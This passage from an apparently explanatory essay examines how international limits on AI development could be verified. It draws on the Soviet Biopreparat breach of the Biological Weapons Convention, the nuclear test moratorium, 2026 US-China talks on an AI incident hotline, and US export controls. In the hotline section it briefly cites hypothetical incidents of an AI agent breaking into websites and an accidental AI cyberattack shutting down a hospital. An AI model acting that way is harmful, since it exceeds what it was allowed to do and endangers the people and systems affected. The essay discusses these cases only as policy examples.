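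The moratorium still gave the world almost three years with very few tests. It also didn't prevent a later agreement. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. But a bomb test is much easier to detect than a training run, so this episode is better evidence that rivals can hold back for a while than that they could verify a limit on AI.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

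The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a state can secretly break a ban that has no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention, but in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

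In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. The convention offered little help because complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The best evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. D, measured from the convention's entry into force, was about five years for a serious suspicion and 14 for strong inside evidence.

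America lost little by this delay, because it had already decided it could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. A rival's secret lead in AI might be much more damaging. However, a frontier training run would probably be harder to hide than a biological laboratory, because it needs far more power and specialized equipment. Research on training methods is more like the biological case, since a few people can do it in an ordinary building. Pasechnik's defection also suggests that a treaty should protect whistleblowers, because insiders may reveal activity that satellites miss.

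Besides catching cheats, inspections can reassure honest countries. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. America had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969, but the convention gave it no good way to prove this.

### US-China talks since September 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the agreement was one of eight points in a wider understanding that also covered tariffs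 and trade. A trade dispute could therefore disrupt the AI talks.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11 that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the warning channel. He was still expecting them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the comments it quotes are consistent with what both governments announced in September.

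Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI development. An incident channel might still help them agree to later, because both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, as Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would also have to agree on which incidents count. Triolo suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, while Kyle Chan expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would give officials practice in sharing sensitive facts about AI, though not about how fast each side was developing it.

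Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The obstacle, he says, is that China is behind America but close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent's position has changed a little, though he is still far from accepting inspectors in American data centres. In September he said that nothing would matter if China won, but by November he argued that the two countries could combine competition with responsible leadership.

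### Would a larger lead make agreement easier?

Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to increase its leverage in negotiations. A bigger lead makes it safer to slow down alone. If tighter controls produced the 12-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible, a complete stop followed by the same five-month delay would leave a lead of seven months instead of two.

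A bigger lead could also persuade China to negotiate. If McGuire is right that China refuses to negotiate because it hopes to catch up, controls that made catching up look impossible would weaken one of its reasons for refusing. They would also leave it with fewer chips for a secret project.

But if the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, China gains little from signing. Beijing has already rejected Amodei's plan, which combined pacing with tighter controls. A government that believes a larger lead is always better may also become less interested in a deal after each success.

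Export controls also make verification harder over time. They encourage smuggling, which puts chips where inspectors can't easily find them. They also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Fithian says China has probably come closer to doing so than any other country because the West has shut it out. A complete Chinese supply chain would remove the bottleneck that the hardwired pause depends on.

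The controls are therefore most useful as something to trade, and their value will fall as China learns to do without foreign equipment. The United States could offer China more chips if they went to data centres that both countries could monitor. This would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections and might reduce its need for smuggled chips, but it would also shorten the American lead. Washington would have to decide in advance how many months of that lead it would give up for a verified limit.
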